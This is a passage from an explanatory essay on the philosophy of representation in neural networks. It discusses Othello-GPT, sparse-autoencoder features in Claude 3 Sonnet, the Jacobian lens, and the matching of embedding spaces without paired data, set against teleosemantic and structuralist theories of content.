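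Boards that no legal game can produce are the best evidence against the view that the code is about lists, because no list leads to them. When Li and colleagues put such a board into the vectors, the model still predicted the moves that would be legal on it. The discs explain why the codes for the squares combine well, since a move is legal because of the discs in line with it, not the order they arrived in. A critic can still say that the code for each square is about a set of lists and that these codes happen to combine well. But on Shea's theory content has to explain success, which favours the board.

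Vafa and colleagues' result suggests a third candidate, the set of legal next moves. This may describe the last layers well. It fits the earlier code less well, because changing one square in that code alters several possible moves at once, as the rules of Othello require. The code is probably about an abstract board, the arrangement that the rules refer to, whether or not anyone has set out discs on a table.

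### Selection before use

Wu (2026), in *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis*, argues that teleosemantics and several rival theories cannot explain how a system first comes to have representations. Each theory relies at some point on ideas that apply only to systems that already have representations, a pattern Wu calls the *Representation Presupposition structure*. Any explanation of the first representations in these terms therefore assumes part of what it is meant to explain, which Wu calls the *Representation Regress*. For Othello-GPT, the worry is that training can favour a state for carrying information about D4 only if something in the network already uses that information, and such organised use is what teleosemantics was supposed to explain.

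The way networks learn suggests that a code for the board and the network's use of that code can develop together, without either being finished first. An untrained network already carries some information about the board by accident, since a probe on it does better than always guessing "empty". A later layer with random weights will respond slightly to that information. If the response happens to improve the predictions a little, gradient descent strengthens both the code and its use, and can do so again at the next step.

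Wu could accept all this and say that it explains only a *statistical encoding*, a state that captures regularities in data. Wu reserves the term *content-manipulable representation* for a state that stands for something, that the system uses according to what it stands for, and that can be wrong by the system's own standard. The board code seems able to meet the first two requirements, but the third is harder. When Li and colleagues changed the value of a square at one layer, the next layer partly restored the original. This looks like a correction, but the network may just have worked out the square again from the moves, without registering an error.

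### Lived experience

Cojocariu (2026) holds that grounding needs lived experience. On this view, Othello-GPT would have no grounded states, however well it did on the four tests, because it has presumably never experienced a board, a disc or a game. Coelho Mollo and Millière would answer that this confuses referential grounding with sensorimotor grounding or with understanding. They can cite Millikan's account of the frog's signal, which explains the signal's content without saying whether the frog feels anything.

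That answer depends on a theory of content that leaves out experience, and Cojocariu rejects such a theory. Further experiments on Othello-GPT would not help much, because both sides can agree on the results of every probe and intervention and still disagree about whether the code is grounded.

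## Unlabelled features found inside large language models

Researchers who probed Othello-GPT knew what to look for, because the rules of the game refer to 64 squares and to whose turn it is. Ordinary text has no such rules, so researchers studying a language model often have to find its features first and name them afterwards, and they can give a real feature the wrong name.

### The sentiment neuron

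In an early case, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever at OpenAI (2017, *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*) trained a network for about a month on the text of 82 million Amazon product reviews, without the star ratings. The network read one byte at a time (usually one character in English text), updated a state of 4,096 numbers, called units, and predicted the next byte.

Radford and colleagues then trained simple classifiers to tell favourable reviews from unfavourable ones using only this state. They added a penalty that pushes a classifier to rely on few units, and one unit stood out. A threshold on that unit alone classified 92.30% of IMDB film reviews correctly, compared with 92.88% for a classifier that could use all 4,096 units.

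The researchers also had the network write reviews while they held the unit at 1 or −1 for every character. At 1 the network wrote praise, such as "Best hammock ever!", and at −1 it mostly wrote complaints about broken products and wasted money. Some of the negative reviews also contained praise, perhaps because the training data had more than five times as many five-star reviews as one-star ones.

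It makes sense that the network tracked tone, because pleased and displeased customers use different words. It is less clear why the information ended up in one unit, since a rotated code could have spread it over many. The network multiplies units one by one, which Radford and colleagues suggest may favour codes that line up with individual units. That would be an example of the built-in preferences that a method needs, according to Locatello and colleagues' theorem.

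People also contributed more than the phrase "without labels" implies. Radford and colleagues chose product reviews because they wanted a good representation of sentiment, and they used labelled reviews to find the unit. The name "sentiment" may also be too broad. On Yelp reviews of businesses, accuracy using the network's full state levelled off after about ten labelled examples. The researchers suggest that the network had not learned about qualities such as hospitality, which matter in reviews of businesses but not of products.

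### Sparse autoencoders

Most units in large language models are hard to interpret because each one responds in several unrelated contexts. One explanation is *superposition*, the hypothesis that a model represents more features than its vectors have dimensions. It could do this by giving each feature its own direction, nearly at right angles to the others, as long as few features are active at once.

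A *sparse autoencoder* looks for such directions. Instead of using a bottleneck, it re-expresses a model's vector x as a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of which are zero. Each number belongs to an entry in a learned dictionary:

fᵢ = max(0, wᵢ · x + cᵢ)
x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f_n d_n

Here fᵢ is the activity of entry i, dᵢ is its direction, and x̂ is the rebuilt vector. Training adjusts w, c, d and b to lower the average of

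‖x − x̂‖² + λ (f₁‖d₁‖ + f₂‖d₂‖ + … + f_n‖d_n‖)

The squared distance is the reconstruction error. The rest, weighted by λ, is a penalty on activity. The penalty includes the length of each direction because the autoencoder could otherwise avoid it by combining small activities with long directions.

Suppose x is (3, 4), b is zero, λ is 1, and the dictionary has three entries of length 1:

d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0, 1), d₃ = (0.6, 0.8)

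Activities of 3 for d₁ and 4 for d₂ rebuild x exactly, with a loss of 3 + 4 = 7. An activity of 5 for d₃ alone also rebuilds x exactly, with a loss of 5. Lowering that activity to 4.5 gives (2.7, 3.6), which has an error of 0.3² + 0.4² = 0.25 and a slightly lower loss of 0.25 + 4.5 = 4.75.

The penalty therefore favours one entry over two. If d₁ corresponded to San Francisco and d₂ to bridges, a researcher might name d₃ "Golden Gate Bridge". With a dictionary that lacked d₃, the researcher would describe the same vector as a combination of San Francisco and bridges, although the model had not changed.

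### Raising entries in Claude 3 Sonnet

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues applied this method to Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet in *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024). They trained dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million entries on vectors from the model's middle layer. On average, fewer than 300 entries were active for each token, and together they accounted for at least 65% of the variation in the vectors. About 65% of the entries in the largest dictionary were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens, which leaves about 12 million working entries.

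One entry responded most strongly to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. It also responded to the bridge's Wikipedia article in languages such as Japanese, Russian and Greek, and to pictures of the bridge, although the researchers had trained the dictionary only on text. When they held the entry's activity at ten times its normal maximum, the model began to describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge.

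Ten times the maximum is far outside anything that ordinary text produces, and many kinds of disturbance could leave a model preoccupied with a bridge. An entry for addition gives more precise evidence. It was active for code functions that add numbers, including those that only call another function that adds. When Templeton and colleagues asked the model for the output of code that multiplies 1 by 2, it normally gave 2. With the addition entry at five times its maximum, it gave 3, with the explanation that the function returns the sum of its inputs. The output matched the false internal state rather than the code, as it did with the altered boards in Othello-GPT.

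The name researchers give a feature can change as they test it further. One feature was active when code contained the variable "right" misspelled as "rihgt", in three programming languages. It was not active for the same misspelling in an English sentence, so "typo" was too broad a name. But it was also active for division by zero and invalid inputs, so "typo in code" was too narrow. Templeton and colleagues settled on errors in code, and added that the feature may not cover every kind. When they raised its activation on a correct program, the model invented an error message. When they set its activation far below zero on a faulty program, the model gave the output that the program would have produced without the fault.

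### How an entry gets its name

A person usually names an entry by reading the passages where it is most active. That is impossible for millions of entries, so researchers have another language model do much of the reading and naming. Templeton and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus rate, from 0 to 3, how well a proposed name fitted the passages that activated an entry. They also had it write its own explanation of an entry and then use that explanation to predict how active the entry would be in passages it had not seen. Judged by these predictions, 100 random entries were significantly easier to explain than 100 random neurons.

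Templeton and colleagues rated four features in detail and found that the names fitted passages with strong activity very well. They had picked those features for being easy to interpret, though, and the fit was worse where activity was weak. The Golden Gate Bridge feature was weakly active for other San Francisco landmarks, and a feature for transport infrastructure was weakly active for instructions about which holes to put mechanical parts through. These cases can be read as noise, as evidence that the name is too narrow, or as a sign that the model treats them as poor examples of the same thing. Each reading gives the feature a different content, and the ratings don't settle which is right.

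The ratings also test only whether a bridge is present when the entry is active, not whether the entry is active whenever a bridge is present. Templeton and colleagues found the second hard to measure, partly because collecting an unbiased sample of texts about a concept is difficult. An entry named "Golden Gate Bridge" might be for a narrower set of contexts that dominates the top examples.

### Different dictionaries and random networks

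In 2025, Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained dictionaries of about 131,000 entries on the same part of Llama 3 8B, a language model from Meta, using the same data but different random seeds. Only about 30% of the entries had a counterpart in the other run. Paulo and Belrose concluded that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up a model's vectors but should not be read as a full list of the features the model uses.

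In the worked example, this could happen if one run learned an entry for the bridge and another learned separate entries for the city and for bridges. A person could find a sensible name for every entry in either dictionary. If both dictionaries also rebuild the vectors about equally well, the loss gives no reason to prefer one set of names.

Thomas Heap and colleagues trained dictionaries on networks whose weights were random numbers. An automatic naming procedure like the one described above rated the entries about as easy to interpret as those from trained networks. This happens because a random network still turns the same word into similar vectors each time, so a dictionary can learn an entry that is active for "bridge", and anyone who reads the examples will name it correctly. The regularity comes from the text, and the network has learned nothing about bridges.

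Both objections have answers. Paulo and Belrose themselves found that dictionaries trained with the kind of penalty used on Claude 3 Sonnet agreed more across random seeds than a newer type that fixes the number of active entries. Later in 2025, Xiangchen Song and colleagues argued that researchers should explicitly aim for agreement between runs. With suitable design choices, they reached 0.80 for the newer type on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. This score is not directly comparable with a percentage of shared entries.

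The result with random networks casts more doubt on the automatic ratings than on the interventions. No single word connects a misspelled variable with division by zero, so an entry that covers both is unlikely to come from the wording alone. A random network also cannot do addition, so no entry could switch that ability on. A good name for an entry therefore needs evidence of how the model uses it, as well as of which passages activate it. Templeton and colleagues say they had no rigorous way to check this for their dictionaries as a whole.

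By 2026, sparse autoencoders had become one tool among several. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) note that they take a lot of compute to train and that each dictionary entry still needs interpreting. They use the entries mainly to check results from another method, which assigns names differently.

### From a described scene to a spoken word

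A dictionary shows which elements a vector contains, but not how the network connects them. In *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models* (2026, first posted in October 2025), Wu, Ma and colleagues examined one such connection, between a word and the surroundings in which people use it.

They trained small models on transcripts of conversations with children, which include notes about the scene, such as "takes book from mother". Each word had two unrelated tokens, one for the notes and one for speech. The "book" in a scene note and the "book" that a child says were initially as different to the models as any two words, so the models had to learn any link between them.

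To test for a link, Wu and colleagues gave the model a scene note about a book and an unfinished spoken sentence, "I love this". They compared the probability of the spoken word "book" with its probability after a note about something else, such as a toy:

gain = average of log( P(word | matching scene) / P(word | other scene) )

If the matching scene raises the probability from 0.01 to 0.04, the gain is log 4, or about 1.39. The test covered 100 common nouns, with ten sentence frames for each and the other 99 nouns as mismatches.

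The gain grew during training in transformers, the type of network behind most language models, and in Mamba-2, a newer design. Early on, it was largest for words whose two tokens often occurred near each other in the training text. Later it kept growing while this relationship weakened, so counting which tokens occur together can't fully explain it. An LSTM, an older design that compresses everything it has read into one running state, showed almost no gain. (The network with the sentiment unit was a variant of this design. A running state can carry the general tone of a review, but it may be a poor place to keep a particular noun for later.)

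Wu and colleagues then looked for the parts of a 12-layer transformer that produced the gain. A transformer's *attention heads* move information from earlier positions in the text to later ones. The researchers called a head an aggregate head if at least 30% of its influence on the prediction ran from the matching scene word to the position just before the spoken word. By the end of training, there were about seven such heads on average, mostly in layers 7 and 8.

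Switching these heads off raised the model's surprisal, −log P, for the correct word from 4.77 to 5.62, whereas switching off the same number of random heads left it at 4.76. If the logarithms are natural, the typical probability of the correct word fell to about 43% of its earlier value. Other heads, in layers 3 and 4, gathered information at the scene word, but removing them made no such difference.

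This is good evidence for a specific route through the network, from the word in the scene note to the word in speech. "Symbol grounding" is a doubtful name for it, because the scene notes are themselves words that a transcriber wrote. The heads therefore connect symbols with other symbols, as the entries in Harnad's Chinese dictionary do. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment can be seen as a study of "symbol binding", which is a better description.

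Their second experiment has a stronger claim to the name. It used photographs instead of notes, and typed questions and answers about them instead of speech. An image network trained only on pictures turned the photographs into vectors. The model again assigned the right word a higher probability when the object was in the picture. Removing heads that carried information mainly from the object's part of the image raised surprisal from 7.69 to 8.96, while removing random heads raised it to 8.11. This is a causal link from a picture of a thing to the word for it, of the kind Harnad asked for, though the words still came from people. Wu and colleagues also found heads with a similar pattern in LLaVA, a full-sized model, but did not test them by removing them. LLaVA's image vectors come from CLIP, so captions had already influenced them.

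### Words a model is ready to say

Gurnee and colleagues, at Anthropic, approached the naming problem from the output side. Their *Jacobian lens* measures how a small change to a vector h in one layer affects the model's final vector, at the same position in the text and at later ones. They averaged this effect over 1,000 sample texts to get a table J for each layer:

J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h

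A model already has a table W that turns its final vector into a score for every token. Leaving out a scaling step, the lens applies both tables to h:

scores = W J h

The tokens with the highest scores are the ones that h would tend to make the model output at some point, across many contexts. Each token thus has its own direction in each layer. The word that a direction promotes serves as its name, so nobody has to read examples to name it. This name describes an effect on the output, whereas the name of a dictionary entry usually starts as a description of the input.

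Most of the experiments used Claude Sonnet 4.5. In one, the model had to complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". "Spider" had a high score in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the question nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the amounts of the "spider" and "ant" directions and left the rest of the vector unchanged, the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions with an unstated middle step, similar swaps produced the new answer in 70% of cases.

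The "spider" direction might have contained a bit of "8", so Gurnee and colleagues also exchanged the directions for the answers. Those exchanges worked only in later layers, while exchanging the animals took effect about 17% earlier in the network. This suggests the model used the animal to work out the number.

The directions account for only a small part of what the model represents. About 25 are meaningfully active at a time, and they never explain more than 10% of the variation in the vectors. To test whether this part mattered more than the rest, the researchers built a vector for each unspoken concept from the average activity in texts that implied it. They then split each vector into a part that a few lens directions could reproduce and a remainder. Swapping the lens part changed the answer on 61% of 90 questions. Swapping the much larger remainder changed it on 28%, and on only 6%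 when the researchers stopped the remainder from affecting the lens directions in later layers.

Other tasks did not depend on these directions. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model a passage in Spanish and replaced the "Spanish" direction with the "French" one. When they asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the answer changed from Gabriel García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But when they asked the model to continue the passage, it still wrote in Spanish. The model must therefore also represent the language in some other form. Removing the ten most active directions at each position also affected some tasks much more than others. Accuracy on questions with a hidden middle step fell to near zero in the strongest version of this test, but the model could still answer multiple-choice questions and classify reviews by sentiment.

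The name "the direction for Spanish" is misleading if it suggests that the model represents Spanish nowhere else. A more cautious name would be "the representation of Spanish that the model uses to answer questions about the language".

The method covers only concepts that have a one-token name, and it lists them without showing how they relate. Some of the lists made no sense to the researchers. Exchanges involving number words often failed, either because the model handles small numbers some other way or because its representation of them doesn't match the directions for the words.

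A label can be doubtful even when the reading is clear. When the researchers told the model not to think about something while it copied a sentence, the forbidden concept usually appeared in the reading anyway. "Damn" also appeared, in 82% of trials, compared with 30% for the same model before Anthropic trained it to be an assistant. Gurnee and colleagues tentatively call this a trace of metacognition, meaning that the model registers its own failure. The experiment shows that a direction promoting "damn" is active after such an instruction. As they admit, it does not show that the failure activated this direction, since the instruction alone could have done so.

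### The workspace label

"Global workspace" is a broader label, taken from neuroscience. According to global workspace theory, the brain runs many specialised processes in parallel, and information becomes consciously accessible when it enters a shared space that many of them can read. Gurnee and colleagues argue that the lens directions play a similar role, because the model can report what they contain, reason with it and use it in different tasks.

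The method partly guarantees the first of these, because it selects directions for their effect on the model's output, but it does not guarantee the others. To test whether different tasks can use the same direction, the researchers replaced, for instance, the direction for "France" with the one for "China" in questions about capitals, languages and continents. Across 16 kinds of question, the swap produced the right new answer in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled its strength. Most failures involved concepts that were only weakly present to begin with.

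The label is easy to misread because the theory concerns conscious access. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether the model has experiences, and Hugging Face's *J-Space*, a blog post on the method, likewise concludes that the findings don't show whether Claude has them. Anthropic also invited comments from Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, two of the neuroscientists who developed the version of the theory behind much of the work. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), Dehaene and Naccache say the paper was still changing while they discussed it with one of its authors, partly in response to their questions. Their commentary is therefore not an independent review of a finished result.

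Several parts of the theory have no clear match in the model. Gurnee and colleagues found no separate specialist processes competing for entry to the workspace. The brain's workspace also depends on recurrent connections, which send signals back to earlier stages. For each token, a transformer passes information through its layers in only one direction, though the researchers suggest that a long series of layers may do the same job as recurrence. If recurrence turns out to be essential, the results of the exchanges would still be valid, but "workspace" would be the wrong name for what they found.

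## Matching two models' codes without a dictionary

Researchers named features inside Claude based on the passages that activated them or the words they promoted. A structural theory of content instead holds that an element of a code stands for something because of its place in a pattern of relations. On this view, "cat" is the element close to "dog" and far from "aeroplane". If such patterns are distinctive enough, it should be possible to match the elements of two codes without knowing what any of them stands for. Researchers have tried this with languages, text models and pictures.

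### Two languages and no translation pairs

A word vector is a list of numbers that a program computes for a word from the words that appear near it in a large body of text. In 2013, Tomas Mikolov and colleagues noticed that the vectors of different languages form similar patterns. They used 5,000 known translation pairs to fit a linear map from the vectors of one language to those of another. Conneau, Lample and colleagues fitted such a map without any known pairs in *Word Translation Without Parallel Data* (2017).

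The researchers started with vectors of 300 numbers, trained separately on each language's Wikipedia, and looked for a table of numbers W that transforms the English vectors so that they resemble, say, the Spanish ones. As in InfoGAN, a discriminator learns to tell the two sets apart, while training adjusts W to make this harder. The researchers kept W close to a rotation, which preserves the distances between the English words. This method can work only if the cloud of vectors has an irregular shape, because a perfectly round cloud, like the Gaussian one in which an image code could rotate freely, looks the same however it is rotated.

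The first rough match then supplied its own dictionary. Conneau and colleagues took frequent words whose vectors were each other's nearest neighbours across the two languages, put the English ones in X and their Spanish partners in Y, and solved for

W\* = the rotation W for which ‖WX − Y‖² is smallest

Some vectors are close neighbours of many others, so simple nearest-neighbour matching produces them too often. Lowering the scores of words in crowded areas raised Spanish-to-English translation accuracy from 78.1% to 83.3%.

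For each test word, the method had to pick a correct translation out of 200,000 candidates. It correctly translated 81.7% of English words into Spanish, 74.0% into German, 44.0% into Russian and 32.5% into Chinese. A map fitted to 5,000 known translation pairs scored 81.4%, 73.5%, 51.7% and 42.7% respectively. The pattern of relations between words could therefore replace the dictionary for Spanish and German, but not fully for more distant languages.

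### Translating between text models

Text-embedding models turn a whole passage into one vector, which search software can compare with others. Two such models usually give the same passage very different vectors. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) introduced vec2vec, which learns to translate between two models' vectors without training on any passage encoded by both. Matching passages is harder than matching words because there is no fixed list of passages. The two models had also processed different passages, so no vector in one collection had an exact match in the other.

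The translator from the first model to the second has three parts, applied from right to left:

F₁ = B₂ ∘ T ∘ A₁

A₁ and T turn the first model's vector into one in a shared space, and B₂ turns that into a vector for the second model. A translator F₂ runs the other way with its own A₂ and B₁ and the same T. Discriminators push the translated vectors to look like the target model's own, and push the shared vectors to look alike whichever model they came from. Another part of the training objective requires that a vector survive a trip into the shared space and back to its own model. A further part, cycle consistency, does the same for a trip through the other model:

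‖F₂(F₁(x)) − x‖²

Cycle consistency alone is not enough, because a translator that turned every cat passage into a dog passage and then back again would get a perfect score. Jha and colleagues therefore also penalised translations that changed the similarities between pairs of vectors.

Each vec2vec translator was trained on a million short passages per model, taken from search queries and Wikipedia answers. The test was to translate a passage's vector and find the closest of 8,192 vectors from the target model. Across 20 pairings of five models, the closest vector came from the same passage 82% to 100% of the time. In six of those pairings, both models were built on BERT, and their vectors already matched almost perfectly without translation. The other 14 are the real test, because their untranslated vectors matched about 0% of the time and vec2vec still reached at least 82%.

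The translated vectors also worked in tools made for the target model. Jha and colleagues ran them through software that reconstructs text from vectors. For the best pairs of models, GPT-4o judged that the reconstructed text contained some information from as many as 80% of a sample of 50 company emails.

The method is fragile, however. For one pair of models, accuracy fell from 91% to 0% when the researchers left out any one of three things: the penalty on disturbed similarities, cycle consistency, or the tuning of settings. They also had to choose the best of several starting points. On medical records, which resemble the training passages much less, accuracy for models with different foundations ranged from 1% to 60%. Translation to or from CLIP scored between 0% and 72%.

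### Similarities between clusters

With so many parts, it is hard to tell how much of vec2vec's success is due to the pattern of relations. Dar (2025), in *mini-vec2vec*, provides a clearer test. He sorted each model's vectors into 20 clusters, on the guess that the clusters would correspond to themes that recur in any large sample of text. He then calculated how similar each cluster's centre was to every other centre in the same model, and matched the two sets by choosing

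π\* = the matching π for which Σ Sᴬ(i, j) · Sᴮ(π(i), π(j)) is largest

where Sᴬ(i, j) is the similarity between centres i and j in the first model, and Sᴮ is the same for the second. Centres that are similar in one model should thus end up paired with centres that are similar in the other.

Dar repeated this 30 times with different clusters and used the matched centres as landmarks. A passage's similarities to the landmarks gave its approximate position in the other model, much as distances to known towns locate a place on a map. He fitted a rotation to these rough pairs, then refined it.

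On the same 20 pairings, the method found the right passage 96% to 100% of the time. It used 60,000 passages and took under ten minutes on an ordinary processor, whereas vec2vec took one to seven days on a graphics processor. For one pair of models, the method often settled on a worse match until Dar used 30 clusters. Since a single linear map, close to a rotation, accounts for almost all of the match, the distances between passages must already have been nearly the same in both codes.

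### Matching pictures to words

All five of those models read text. Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers (2025), in *It's a (Blind) Match! Towards Vision-Language Correspondence without Parallel Data*, tried to match the codes of image models to those of language models. They averaged the vectors for pictures of each of ten kinds of thing, such as cats and aeroplanes, and averaged a language model's vectors for descriptions of each kind. They then compared the distances within each set:

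π\* = the matching π for which Σ l(X(i, j), Y(π(i), π(j))) is smallest

X(i, j) is the distance between kinds of thing i and j in the image code, Y is the same for the language code, and l measures how much two distances differ. Ten items can be matched in 3,628,800 ways, few enough to check every one.

The best results came from DINOv2, an image model trained on pictures without labels or captions. It matched 80% of the kinds correctly on one collection of pictures and 100% on another, compared with 10% for random matching. Most of the 32 image models did better than chance. But only the matching with the best fit was reliable. In one comparison it got all ten kinds right, while search methods that found a worse fit averaged below 40%.

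In this test, people had already sorted the pictures by kind. Schnaus and colleagues also had a clustering program group the pictures, then gave each cluster the name that the matching assigned to it. Up to 51.1% of pictures received the right name, though nobody had ever shown the system a picture together with a word. The researchers still supplied the list of ten names and knew that one would fit each group.

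With more kinds of thing, the researchers had to look for subsets in which the image and language distances agreed, and they used the correct pairs to find them. Matching was often accurate for subsets of fewer than about 40 kinds and got worse for larger ones. Some concepts, such as "freedom of speech", may have no visual counterpart because they don't look like anything.

### The Platonic representation hypothesis

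In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Minyoung Huh and colleagues propose that such matches occur because models trained on different data, and even on different kinds of data, converge on a shared structure as they all approximate the same underlying reality. The name refers to Plato's theory of Ideas, in which the things we perceive are imperfect copies of a single, more real original.

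Their evidence comes from comparing similarities within each model. One measure counts the overlap between an item's nearest neighbours in each code. If the five items closest to "cat" in one model include three of the five closest in the other, the overlap for "cat" is 60%. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, summarise the finding as showing that agreement rises as models get bigger and better, including agreement between image and language models. Jha and colleagues defend the stronger claim that this shared structure can be learned and used for translation without paired examples.

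A re-test by Gröger and colleagues (2026) casts doubt on the trend. According to Landau and Keren, the researchers proved mathematically that larger models offer more opportunities for accidental agreement. When they controlled for this, many of the earlier effects disappeared. Some more modest, local agreement remained, which they call an "Aristotelian" view. This criticism applies to similarity scores and how they grow with model size, but less to the matching experiments, because an accidental resemblance would not help a translator find the right passage among 8,192.

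Landau and Keren object to the explanation more than to the measurements. Models might agree because each has learned the statistics of similar observations, and their agreement does not show that those statistics reveal the structure of reality.

### How much shared data explain

The results on word vectors suggest that similar training text matters a great deal. When Conneau and colleagues switched from vectors trained on general web pages to vectors trained on Wikipedia, English-to-Italian accuracy rose from 45.1% to 66.2%. They looked into the cause for the version with known word pairs, where the gain was 18.8 points and only about two of those points came from a better way of making the vectors. They suggest that words appear in similar combinations in the English and Italian Wikipedias. Similar text may not be enough, though. *Why is unsupervised alignment of English embeddings from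 different algorithms so hard?* (2018) examines a case in which both sets of vectors are for English.

For the text models, the evidence is less direct. Jha and colleagues drew the passages for both models from the same collection, and the poor results on medical records show that the translator depends on that collection. These results don't show how much the two models' own training texts overlapped, or how well the translator would have worked if they hadn't. Researchers could test this by training pairs of models from scratch on texts with more or less overlap in subject and source, then measuring how well the pairs match.

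DINOv2 learned from pictures and was matched with models that learned from text, so shared data in the narrow sense can't explain the match. But people took the photographs and wrote the text, and they live in the same world and notice much the same things. Schnaus and colleagues also found that image and text distances agree less as one shuffles the correct pairs. They add in a footnote that the results hold even for networks with random weights. Some of the agreement may therefore come from the pictures and texts themselves, just as the nameable entries that feature dictionaries found in random networks came from the data.

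### Meaning from preserved similarities

Moisl (2023), in *Intrinsic Lexical Intentionality and the Mathematics of Homomorphism*, argues that codes are about the things that cause them because they preserve the pattern of similarities among those things. He accepts Searle's conclusion that running a program is not enough for meaning and asks what physical mechanism would be. In his model, one network processes spoken words, a second processes what the system sees, and a third associates the two. The third network's internal code is supposed to be the word's meaning.

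The basic component is an autoassociative network, an older name for an autoencoder. Moisl says that the system produces its own codes from its surroundings, and that the things represented determine the codes' physical form and share a similar structure with them. The codes also cause the system's behaviour. He concludes that they are about the world without needing an outside interpreter.

To test the claim about structure, Moisl trained networks on the 26 capital letters, each a grid of 12 by 12 pixels. Each of the 325 pairs of letters has a distance in pixels and a distance in the code. These two sets of distances correlated weakly when the code was very short. The correlation was strong when the code had about 25 numbers or more, and it levelled off at between 0.90 and 0.95. Random patterns of 0s and 1s gave similar results, with maximum correlations of 0.90 to 0.98.

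Moisl says these experiments are not a proof, and training does not require an autoencoder to preserve distances. In a linear network, one could multiply the first number of every code by 10 and have the decoder divide it by 10. The rebuilt letters would be identical, but the distances between codes would change. Any distances the code does preserve are between pixel patterns, so the code may be about strokes rather than letters, as with the digits.

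### Newman's objection

The mathematician Max Newman raised a more general problem in 1928, in a reply to Bertrand Russell's *The Analysis of Matter*. Russell had argued that science reveals only structural properties of reality, a position that Culcu (2025), in *Bridging Philosophy and Machine Learning*, calls structural realism. Newman answered that, if so, we learn almost nothing from science except how many things there are, because given enough things, there is always some relation that arranges them in a given structure.

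Suppose, for example, that a labelled code contains "cat", "dog" and "aeroplane", and an unlabelled code contains items 1, 2 and 3, which are the same distances apart as cat, dog and aeroplane respectively. The table shows how badly each labelling fits for three patterns of distances. Each figure is the sum of the squared differences between the two codes' distances, so 0 is a perfect fit.

| Labels for items 1, 2, 3 | Distances 2, 2, 2 | Distances 2, 5, 5 | Distances 2, 5, 4 |
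|---|---|---|---|
| cat, dog, aeroplane | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| dog, cat, aeroplane | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| cat, aeroplane, dog | 0 | 18 | 18 |
| aeroplane, dog, cat | 0 | 18 | 8 |
| dog, aeroplane, cat | 0 | 18 | 14 |
| aeroplane, cat, dog | 0 | 18 | 14 |

If the distances between cat, dog and aeroplane are all equal, every labelling fits, so the distances can't identify which item is the cat. If only the aeroplane is set apart, at the same distance from the other two, the labels for cat and dog can still be swapped. If all three distances differ, only one labelling fits perfectly. The matching experiments rely on these differences, since a rich code has many unequal distances and few symmetries.

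Real codes agree only roughly, and a small disagreement can make the wrong labelling fit best. Suppose the labelled code has distances 2, 5 and 4, and the unlabelled one has 2, 4.4 and 4.6. The correct labelling now has a misfit of 0.6² + 0.6² = 0.72, but swapping cat and dog reduces it to 0.4² + 0.4² = 0.32.

In these examples, "distance" meant the same thing in both codes. Newman's objection applies when nobody has said which relation to use. For example, we could define the "separation" between a spoon and the Moon as 2, between the spoon and last Tuesday as 5, and between the Moon and last Tuesday as 4. This definition is arbitrary, but logicians count any list that gives each pair a value as a relation. Items 1, 2 and 3 now match the spoon, the Moon and last Tuesday perfectly, and a different list would make them match in a different order. An asymmetric pattern therefore rules out rival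 labellings only after something other than structure has determined which things and which relation to use.

The objection is to inferring what either code represents from a match between the two. It doesn't count against vec2vec as a translator. Jha and colleagues decided in advance which vectors to compare and how to measure their similarity, so the translator could have failed.

### A match between codes and a match with the world

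A unique match between two codes shows that an element of one plays the same role as an element of the other. If one element is already about cats, the match is a good reason to translate the other as "cat", but it can't explain how the first came to be about cats. Two copies of Harnad's Chinese dictionary would match entry by entry, and neither would help a reader who knew no Chinese. The names that Schnaus and colleagues attached to clusters of pictures got their meaning from people.

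Landau and Keren point out that a match also doesn't solve the disjunction problem. If two models both enter their "dog" state when shown a horse in poor light, their codes match perfectly whether or not that counts as a mistake.

Resemblance also works in both directions. If a code resembles the similarities among cats, dogs and aeroplanes, those similarities resemble the code just as much, yet they are not about the code.

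### Replies from structuralists

One reply to Newman is to restrict which relations count. The philosopher David Lewis held that some properties and relations are more natural than others. Things can really be alike in shape, whereas the "separation" of the spoon from Tuesday is only an entry on a list. Counting only natural relations rules out most of the absurd matches, but it may still leave several relations with nearly the same pattern, since cats and dogs are closer to each other than to aeroplanes in ancestry and diet as well as in shape.

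Another reply is to add causes, as Moisl does. Pictures of cats produce item 1, and neither spoons nor Tuesdays do. In the example with distances of 4.4 and 4.6, this causal link makes item 1 the cat even though the swapped labels fit better, so the code is slightly wrong about how far cats are from aeroplanes. The theory can then allow for misrepresentation, whereas a theory based on the best fit alone would tend to change the labels so that the error disappears. But causes now determine the labels, and the structure only adds how the labelled things are related. This brings back the problem of the horse in poor light, since the horse also causes the symbol.

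Shea replies that a correspondence counts towards content only if relations among a system's internal states affect what it does, and the matching relations in the world matter to its success. This excludes relations made by listing arbitrary pairs, which would not help the system. His main example is the rat's hippocampus, where cells that respond to nearby places tend to activate one another. A rat can use those connections to plan a route, and whether it arrives depends on the real layout of the places.

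Landau and Keren recommend a similar change for research on models, from asking whether codes converge to asking what they do in a particular task. Part of the answer is known for the text-embedding models, because search software uses the similarities between their vectors to find related passages. Altering those similarities would change the results, so the structure has a use. But people set the standard for a good result, as they do with the drinks machine.

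## How machine codes compare with human words and thoughts

A vocabulary is also a code. People can see far more shades of colour than they have everyday words for, so each word covers many shades, much as an entry in a speech codebook covers many sounds. Researchers can use information theory to measure how well both kinds of code work, so compression is the easiest way to compare machine codes with human words.

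### Colour words across languages

Languages divide up colours differently. In some, the main colour terms cover only black, white and red. In *Efficient compression in color naming and its evolution* (2018), Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues tested whether these vocabularies are all efficient, meaning that each conveys as much about colours as its complexity allows.

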